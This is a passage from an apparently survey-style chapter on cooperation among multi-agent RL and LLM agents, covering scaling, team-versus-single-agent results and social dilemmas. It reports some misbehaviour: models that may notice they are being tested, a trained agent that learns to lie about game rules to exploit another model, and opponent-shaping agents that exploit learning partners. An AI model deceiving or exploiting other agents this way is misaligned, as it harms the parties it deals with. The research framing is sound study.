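In other settings, researchers do measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values influence its answers, uses a written scale from no sign of awareness to confident statements that the situation is a test. The scale counts remarks about being in a simulated environment as awareness. That rule would need changing for a cooperation game, where the prompt often announces a game with a fixed number of rounds. A model that then calls the situation a game is only repeating the prompt. The relevant sign would be a remark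 that someone is judging whether the model cooperates, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

The closest thing to evidence is an experiment by Huynh and colleagues. Their original prompt called the game a social dilemma, and contributions at zero risk hardly fell when they removed that label along with the moral language. So the models didn't need the label to cooperate, although they may have recognised the game from its rules. Contributions fell sharply in three models when the researchers added an opening about the player's own payoff. But that opening also described the game as a paid experiment, so the drop could be due to the stated goal, the mention of an experiment or both.

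## What happens as the number of agents grows?

Most of the games described so far have two to five players. A warehouse may need hundreds of robots, and developers now run software projects with thousands of language-model agents. A larger system can mean more agents, a harder task or more computation, and these often change together because more agents may need a larger environment.

*Coordination Matters* (2026) changed one factor at a time for MARL agents. Enlarging the space mainly made the agents slower to finish their tasks. Adding agents let the team do more at once, but more of them generally pursued the same tasks. Whether the score rose depended on the training method.

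### Joint actions and noisy rewards

A cook in Overcooked has six actions, so two cooks have 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions. Ten cooks have $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. A program that rated every joint action separately would need that many ratings for a single state of the kitchen.

Value decomposition methods such as QMIX avoid this because each of the ten cooks rates only its own six actions, for 60 ratings in all. But the decomposition also limits which payoffs QMIX can represent, as described earlier.

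Credit assignment also gets harder. All the agents learn from one shared return, which depends partly on the random choices that every other agent made while exploring. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for the variance of agent $i$'s update, $\hat g^i$, in a team of $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g^i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}.$$

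If both variances on the right are 1, the total is 2 for two agents and 100 for a hundred. Averaging over more games reduces the variance in proportion, so the team of a hundred needs 50 times as many games for an equally accurate update. In a one-step game where agents chose among resources of different capacity, Yang and Liu measured a variance of 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. COMA and QMIX reduce this variance, but it still grows with the number of agents because both methods extract each agent's share from the same return.

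The effect appears even in teams of ten. Yang and Liu trained agents to send computing jobs to servers. With two agents, their own method did about as well as MAPPO and independent PPO. Scores were negative, with those closer to zero being better. With ten agents, their method scored −9.7 and the other two about −29, despite 2.5 times as much training.

Their method gives each agent a second signal that doesn't pass through the shared return. Let $x$ be the load on each server, $\tilde x$ the load that queueing theory recommends, and $z^i$ the change in load that agent $i$'s action causes. The training program replaces the usual advantage $A^i$ with

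$$(1-\alpha)\,A^i - \alpha\,\langle x - \tilde x,\; z^i\rangle,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new signal. If a server has three jobs too many and an agent sends it another, the second term penalises that agent by $3\alpha$, whatever the rest of the team did elsewhere. In the one-step game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2.

Yang and Liu used this method to train 1,500 agents in about 35 minutes on a laptop. The agents scored −10.41, only slightly better than the −10.66 scored by a conventional rule that uses information about every server, but they could act without a central dispatcher. The method requires a theory of what a good state of the system looks like, and many tasks have no such theory.

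### Sharing a policy and treating the others as a crowd

If all the agents share one network, adding an agent adds no weights to train. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trained one policy for each of two types of building, in a total of 26.7 minutes on an ordinary processor, and ran the same two policies with 7 to 1,000 agents. According to the paper, methods with a central critic usually handle at most a few dozen agents, and need retraining when the number of agents changes because the critic's input grows with the team.

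With *mean-field* methods, an agent only has to track the share of the population in each state or taking each action, rather than every other agent individually. Suppose 100 identical robots can each be in one of three zones. There are $3^{100}$ possible arrangements, a number with 48 digits, if it matters which robot is where, but only 5,151 if all that matters is how many robots are in each zone.

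*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) reduces this further by looking at a sample of $k$ agents. For a sample $\Delta$, the share in state $s$ is

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\Delta} \mathbb{1}\{s_i = s\}.$$

A sample of ten robots can be divided among the three zones in only 66 ways. But averaging loses information, such as whether a particular robot is blocking a doorway, and it makes little sense when the agents have different abilities or jobs.

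### MAPPO at eight agents

Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much training teams of different sizes need. Each team had to reach as many targets on a grid as it had agents, and random noise sometimes changed the agents' moves. The researchers used larger grids for larger teams to keep the density of targets roughly constant, so that crowding would not distort the comparison.

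In a study by Pezzetti and colleagues, MAPPO with eight agents did not reach the lowest milestone, a 70% rate of reaching targets, within 2 billion interactions. Their own method, SALT, passed 99% with 128 agents. At group sizes where both methods reached a milestone, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

SALT trains a single agent to travel to any given target and to estimate the cost of getting there, $\hat\jmath(s,z)$, from state $s$ to target $z$. A standard algorithm then finds the assignment $\sigma$ of agents to targets with the lowest total:

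$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat\jmath\big(s^i, z^{\sigma(i)}\big).$$

Suppose van A is 2 minutes from the first customer and 3 from the second, and van B is 4 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. Sending A to its nearest customer leaves B with a 9-minute drive, for a total of 11 minutes. Swapping the two customers cuts the total to 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. Ten vans and ten customers have over 3.6 million possible assignments, but the algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the team size.

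Pezzetti and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure to the exponential growth in the number of joint states and actions. But MAPPO doesn't evaluate each joint action separately, so the noise that Yang and Liu describe may be just as important. MAPPO also had to learn who should go where, while SALT already had an algorithm for that.

In a simulation of southern Manhattan's roads, agents trained in a fleet of 20 vehicles also worked in fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining. They cut travel time by a median of 14.8% with one vehicle and 21.3% with 100, compared with following the shortest paths on the map. A single vehicle with a single destination involves no coordination, so most of the gain probably came from better routing around traffic lights and congestion.

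SALT's mathematics assumes that agents don't affect each other's movements and excludes tasks with collisions or strong interactions. The large teams of trained agents in these studies all did work that was fairly easy to divide. Coordination is easier for a thousand agents that rarely get in each other's way than for two cooks sharing a narrow kitchen.

### Channels, context and errors

Prompted LLM agents don't learn from the team's reward, so a larger team doesn't make their learning noisier. But they have more to read. If any agent can write to any other, $n$ agents have

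$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible channels, which is 45 for ten agents and 1,225 for fifty. Routing everything through one of the fifty as coordinator leaves 49 channels.

Suppose each agent sends one 200-token message to everyone in each round. In a team of ten, each agent receives 1,800 tokens per round, or 36,000 over 20 rounds. In a team of fifty, it receives 196,000 over the same 20 rounds. If the scaffold keeps the whole history in the prompt, the agent has to read it again at every step. With a coordinator, the other agents avoid most of this reading, but the coordinator has to handle all their reports and can only pass on a summary.

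Errors accumulate too. If ten agents each write one part of a program and each part works 95% of the time, the whole program works about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). A checker that caught and repaired four out of five faults would raise this to about 90%. Extra agents can also reduce errors by attempting the same part independently, but only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

### When does a team beat one agent?

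Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, on six benchmarks with five arrangements. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations.

One arrangement was a single agent. *Independent* agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. *Decentralised* agents debated with one another. A *hybrid* team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

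The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team replaced it.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
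| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The decentralised team did best in web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, because one can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks are harder to split, because they are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Two of the three did nothing useful, and their messages used up part of the budget.

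Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times in centralised teams. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures caused, not of how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Checking evidently helped, but the comparison favours it because the independent teams could not even vote on their answers.

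### The 45% threshold

To predict when a team would help, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results. The part that depends directly on the single agent's score, $P$, and the number of agents, $n$, is

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,\log(1+n),$$

with both variables rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bracket reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the model predicts that adding agents lowers performance, because there is less left to gain and coordination still costs something.

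On software repair and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly indicated whether a team would help for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. The threshold is approximate, though. The decentralised team did better than a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks, and the centralised team did worse than a single agent that completed only 34% of the command-line tasks.

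The statistical evidence for the exact figure is also weak. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be quite different. When Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities between results on the same benchmark, the falling return from extra agents was no longer a confirmed effect. The single agent's score remained a reliable predictor, but on its own this may mostly show that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

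The full statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors add little to the prediction. The full version is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, but it can't reliably predict success rates on a new benchmark.

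### What the fixed budget rules out

Kim and colleagues fixed the total token budget so that a team couldn't win just by using more tokens, which also meant that each new agent left fewer tokens for the others. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn. A hybrid team needed 44.3 turns, which leaves about 110 tokens per turn. The researchers' formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave only about 30 tokens per turn.

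The main results therefore can't show what happens when each new agent adds its own budget, as it usually would if a company rented more computing power to finish sooner. They also don't measure how much time a team saves by working in parallel. In separate trials with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from expanding a centralised team beyond five.

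### Can one agent do the work of a team?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should usually match a team if both have the same number of tokens for reasoning. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that members of a team write on the basis of $C$. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer, so

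$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The single agent could in principle write the same messages to itself and draw the same conclusion from them, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

The proof assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly and that the team has no information beyond that context. The second assumption fails in Hanabi and in any other task where each agent sees something different. It also fails if team members run searches that the single agent doesn't, which may help explain why teams did so well at financial analysis.

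Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as where a film's director was born. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions. The sequential team solved a question in steps, with a new agent for each step. In the debate, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
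|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the agents had almost no room to reason. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over the debate shrank to less than a point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the debate often scored higher on the harder questions. It is therefore fairer to say that the single agent matched the debate than that it outperformed it, though this may not hold for the other arrangements. Agents could stop before reaching the limit, and the single agent generally used fewer tokens. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens made little difference for any arrangement.

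In tests with the smaller Qwen3-30B, the researchers also damaged the text that the agents read. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly ahead, perhaps because working in steps filtered out some of the random words. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

### Eight agents to build a website

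Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library loan system. The title refers to a book by Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people can slow a software project down. The average number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew, reached its lowest point near eight agents for most applications and six for a cinema booking system, and then rose.

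The total number of tokens still rose with every increase in team size. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight use 40,000 in total, consumption per agent halves, but the website takes four times as many tokens. A team with several idle members would also look efficient by this measure. Consumption per agent doesn't measure quality either, so this result doesn't show that eight agents build the best website.

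Wu and colleagues measured quality in a second experiment, in which a coordinator managed specialised agents. On five applications, this team completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older system with fixed roles, completed 51%. The team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT. In a comparison with Claude Code, which the researchers treat as a single coding agent, the team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. Nearly all of the team's small advantage over Claude Code came from two of the five applications. The researchers didn't vary the team size in this experiment, so it doesn't show how quality changes as agents are added.

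### Large teams at work

Developers have nevertheless run much larger teams. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model fees, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The slides also note that the compiled programs ran less efficiently than those from the standard compiler, GCC, with its optimisations turned off, and that a single unfinished component can hold up all 16 agents.

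In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on one project. They wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. Lin used a team for speed, because single agents handle focused tasks well but are slow on complex projects. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a system of thousands of agents that ran for a week and made most of the changes to an experimental web browser. The browser was never meant for outside users, and Cursor expected faults in the code.

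These reports show that large teams can produce working software. However, they come from companies that sell such systems, and they don't compare the teams with a single agent given the same budget. The projects were also well suited to large teams, because a large program has many separable parts and it is easy to check whether a compiler builds Linux. Results from small teams are less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. Training language models together may help somewhat. In *s³* (2026), groups that had trained with four members still had an advantage at twelve, though every method struggled at sixteen.

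### Training once or paying for every move

Which kind of team is cheaper depends on how many games it plays. Let $K$ be the cost of training, $n$ the number of agents, $\mathcal{H}$ the number of steps in a game, $c$ the cost of running the small network once and $\ell$ the cost of one call to a language model. Over $G$ games, the two kinds of team cost

$$K + G\,n\,\mathcal{H}\,c \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\,n\,\mathcal{H}\,\ell.$$

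Suppose training costs $1,000, a call costs one cent and the small network costs almost nothing to run. Ten text agents that each make 400 moves cost $40 per game, so training pays for itself after 25 games. With fifty agents, a game costs $200, and training would pay for itself after five games if it still cost $1,000. In practice, $\ell$ also rises with team size when each agent has to read messages from all the others.

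The comparison also depends on how often the task changes. A MARL team that has trained in one kitchen may need to spend $K$ again to learn the next, so prompted agents would be cheaper in this example if the kitchen changed every ten games. Prompted agents are also more economical when each call accomplishes a lot. A call that writes a whole function for a compiler can be worth far more than one that moves a cook one square, and no MARL agent trained from random weights in a simulator has yet learned to write a compiler.

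## What happens when the agents' interests conflict?

Most of the teams described so far had a common goal, even when their members pursued it badly. Agents that act for different people or companies may not have one. An agent in the office game gained nothing by withholding information, whereas an agent in a social dilemma benefits from refusing to help.

### Why selfish learners defect

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the following payoffs, with the agent's own points first.

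| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$. The agent's expected reward, and the rate at which it changes with $p$, are

$$J = 3pq + (1-p)(1+4q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = -(1+q).$$

The slope is negative for every value of $q$, so a learner that follows its own reward keeps lowering $p$. Its partner does the same, and each ends up with 1 point instead of 3. The conflict comes entirely from giving each agent its own reward. If both were rewarded with the sum of their points, cooperating would raise that reward from 2 to 5 when the partner defects and from 5 to 6 when the partner cooperates.

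Repeating the game can make cooperation the more rewarding choice. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always cooperates with this player earns $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. One that always defects earns $5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 14$, and one that alternates, starting with a defection, earns about 26, so even a selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat.

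But the partner has to reciprocate already. Suppose the partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected, by a margin $d$, and the agent itself cooperates with probability $p$ whatever has happened. Cooperating now costs the agent $1+q$ points and earns it $\gamma d(4-p)$ in the next round. If both players cooperate half the time, the gain exceeds the cost only when

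$$0.9 \times 3.5\,d > 1.5, \quad \text{which means} \quad d > 0.48.$$

A partner with random weights barely reacts to what the agent did, so $d$ is close to zero. Both agents then learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), strategies trained with a memory of one round reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs no longer posed a dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes cooperative solutions as "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners.

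Agents with conflicting interests can still learn to cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of selfish learners could reach either permanent defection or stable, nearly optimal cooperation, depending on how much their learning rates varied. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) also describes learners that sustained some cooperation by repeating a move that had worked and switching after one that hadn't.

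### Training makes language models greedy

A language model's training text includes a great deal about reciprocity, so we might expect the model to avoid this trap. Piche and colleagues tested this with small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model against itself in three ten-round games.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma above, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each agent values each type of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. They propose their shares at the same time, and if they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests.

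Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1 point. Each agent sends one message, then both propose how many coins to keep. If they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to the winner, they earn 100 points in total, or an average of 50 each if they win equally often. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins evenly, so the winner earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of $(50+5)/2 = 27.5$.

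The training method was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of similar attempts. Each agent was rewarded only for its own points. In all three games, all the models ended with roughly the payoffs of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs began above that level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

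A model that has not had this training can be easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single training run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort and might have caught the lie with more reasoning.

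Agents trained on the sum of both players' points earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum, when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 points while the greedy agents earned 50.6. An agent that will meet unfamiliar agents with other goals needs to cooperate without being so easy to exploit.

### Advantage Alignment

In *opponent shaping* methods, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA, simulates the partner's next learning update and works out how the agent's policy would influence it. LOLA can produce tit-for-tat, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which is too much for language models.

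*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) avoids the simulated update by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. An action's value to the partner depends partly on how the agent will respond to it, so the agent can encourage helpful actions by treating the partner well afterwards and discourage harmful ones by treating it badly.

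Let $A_t^1$ be the agent's advantage in round $t$ and $A_t^2$ its partner's. In Piche and colleagues' version, an advantage is the player's return from that round onwards, minus the average return in other games with the same random set-up. Ordinary training would reinforce the agent's move in proportion to $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1.$$

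- $A_t^1$ is the agent's own interest. With $\beta = 0$, it is all that remains, and the method becomes ordinary multi-agent GRPO.
- The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more.
- $A_t^2$ measures how well the partner does from this round on.
- $\beta$ sets the weight of the extra term, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3, so $A_t^1 = -1$ and $A_t^2 = 3$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is 1.35 times the sum. If the agent has been doing well and the sum is 2, its credit for cooperating is $-1 + 2.7 = 1.7$, and training reinforces the move. If it has been doing badly and the sum is −2, the credit is $-1 - 2.7 = -3.7$, and training discourages the move. The agent learns to cooperate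 after being treated well and to stop after being treated badly.

When the weight $\beta$ was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

The training program uses both players' rewards to compute the term, but the trained agent sees only what a normal player would. Piche and colleagues also had agents play half their training games against older versions of themselves. Without these games, training in Split No-Comm collapsed into greedy play.

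### What Advantage Alignment achieved

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 of a possible 3 points when playing against themselves. They cooperated with an agent that always cooperates and lost only the first round to one that always defects. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's score first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
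|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained agents did much better with each other than greedy agents did with each other, and greedy agents gained little from exploiting them. The trained agents weren't entirely fair, since they took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other games.

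Piche and colleagues also fixed the weights of these agents and trained a new selfish agent against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent learned to cooperate because it earned more that way. This is strong evidence that the agents' reciprocity changed their partner's incentives, though only in a two-player game.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs in each of the two splitting games ended at the greedy level. These runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, so the cause may be partly technical. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any point where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such a point, so the method makes mutual defection easier to avoid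 but doesn't remove it.

An agent can also use opponent shaping to exploit a partner that is still learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on their own rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both ended up earning 1.00 point per round. They then replaced one copy with a "shaper", which updated its weights only after watching its partner learn through five games. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, far less than the partner would have earned by defecting. When the researchers gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, it steered its partner toward mutual cooperation instead, and the partner's score rose to 2.86.

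### Do prompted agents respond to their partners?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4, however, never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

More recent models defect when the prompt gives them a selfish goal and the game has only one round. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. This shows that one sentence in the prompt can override the models' cooperative norms, but not that they lack such norms, since the instruction calls for defecting.

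The norms are easier to see when the models have no stated goal. In the collective-risk game described earlier, six players build up a shared pool to avoid a possible loss, and most models contributed about an equal share whatever the risk. Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the models adjust to other players by placing one model among five scripted partners that either never contributed or always contributed the maximum. In both cases the model's best response was to contribute nothing, because its contribution could not change whether the pool reached its target.

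Every model contributed something. A model might reasonably contribute at first while it learns what its partners do, so the clearest test is how much it contributes once the outcome is certain. At that point, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing. Qwen3-235B contributed another 12 of its 40 units and Grok 4.20 another 11, even though their partners gave nothing. In total, Qwen contributed about 30 units with these partners, compared with 18 when it played with copies of itself.

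Most of these models respond to their partners, but in simple ways. With partners that contributed a fixed amount, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the contributions of every model but Grok, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player that always made the best reply. People seem more sensitive to risk. Huynh and colleagues note that in an earlier study with people playing this game, half the groups succeeded at a 90% risk and none did at a 10% risk.

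Mixing models could also make a group fail. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target by each paying exactly an equal share. Replacing one with Qwen cut the success rate to 11 games in 30, because Qwen usually skipped its last payment and nobody had paid extra to cover it. Groups of Claude or Grok paid more than they needed to, so they could absorb the loss. Most models also paid less when several of their partners were copies of Grok, which paid generously.

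### When users copy whatever earns most

Prompted agents don't learn from their losses, but their users can replace them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate this replacement in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. In half the prompts, they asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs, written for three games, could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to a model.

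One game is a public good. Each of $n$ players keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. If $n_c$ players contribute, player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{2n_c}{n} + \mathbb{1}\{i \text{ keeps its point}\}.$$

Each player earns 2 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. A contributor gets back 0.5 points of its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The other games are a collective-risk dilemma, in which half the players must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game in which players draw on a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much.

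Many of the programs reacted to other players. In the public goods game, the typical collective program from Claude or GPT behaved much like a rule to contribute if at least one of three partners had contributed in the last round. Gemini's was closer to requiring all three. In the resource game, the programs responded mostly to how much of the resource remained and less to who had taken it.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user compared scores with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had scored higher. The table shows the result after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0%, the worst possible outcome for the group, to 100%, the best.

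| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Some groups of four consist entirely of collective players by chance, and their high scores attract imitators. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of collective players, and a selfish player in one can benefit from others' contributions with little effect on the total. The figures depend on how strongly users favour higher scores, but larger groups did worse at the other strengths of this preference too. Real users may stay with a familiar product or care about more than their payoff.

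Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that a larger population could help cooperation. The two results are compatible, because they kept six players in each game and enlarged only the population the players were drawn from. Within one group, whoever contributes least earns most, so selection among six agents favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, agents are also compared with members of other groups, and a model that makes its own group fail can earn less than they do. At moderate and high risk, selection in this larger population favoured Gemini, which contributed its exact share.

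### The newest models in longer dilemmas

Matrix games may make dilemmas look simpler than they are. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model, which move around a grid and collect apples. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns no reward. In OpenHarvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby. The agents can't talk to each other and have to work out some of the rules by experiment over five rounds of up to 400 steps.

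Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in both games, but learning the rules didn't solve the dilemma. In OpenCleanup, fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river. In OpenHarvest, every team eventually used up the apples. When Guo and colleagues mixed five different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean in OpenCleanup but lowered its own score by doing so, while a single cooperator in OpenHarvest could not keep the apples from running out. Each model played only three configurations of each game, so the ranking of the models is less certain than their shared failure to solve the dilemma.

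Both kinds of agent can ruin a shared resource, but for different reasons. An agent trained on its own reward follows that incentive even when doing so harms everyone, including itself. A prompted agent starts from norms it learned in pretraining and later training, which may lead it to contribute a fair share for no benefit, trust a liar, or defect because the prompt names a selfish goal. These norms also last in a population only as long as users keep choosing agents that follow them. When users copy whichever agents earn the most, their choices can push the population in the same direction as training on individual reward.

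### Can institutions make cooperation pay?

Human societies rely on contracts, courts and reputations as well as good character, and similar institutions might be enough to get language-model agents to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by adding one mechanism at a time to their four dilemmas. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

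| Mechanism | Average across all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | not measured |
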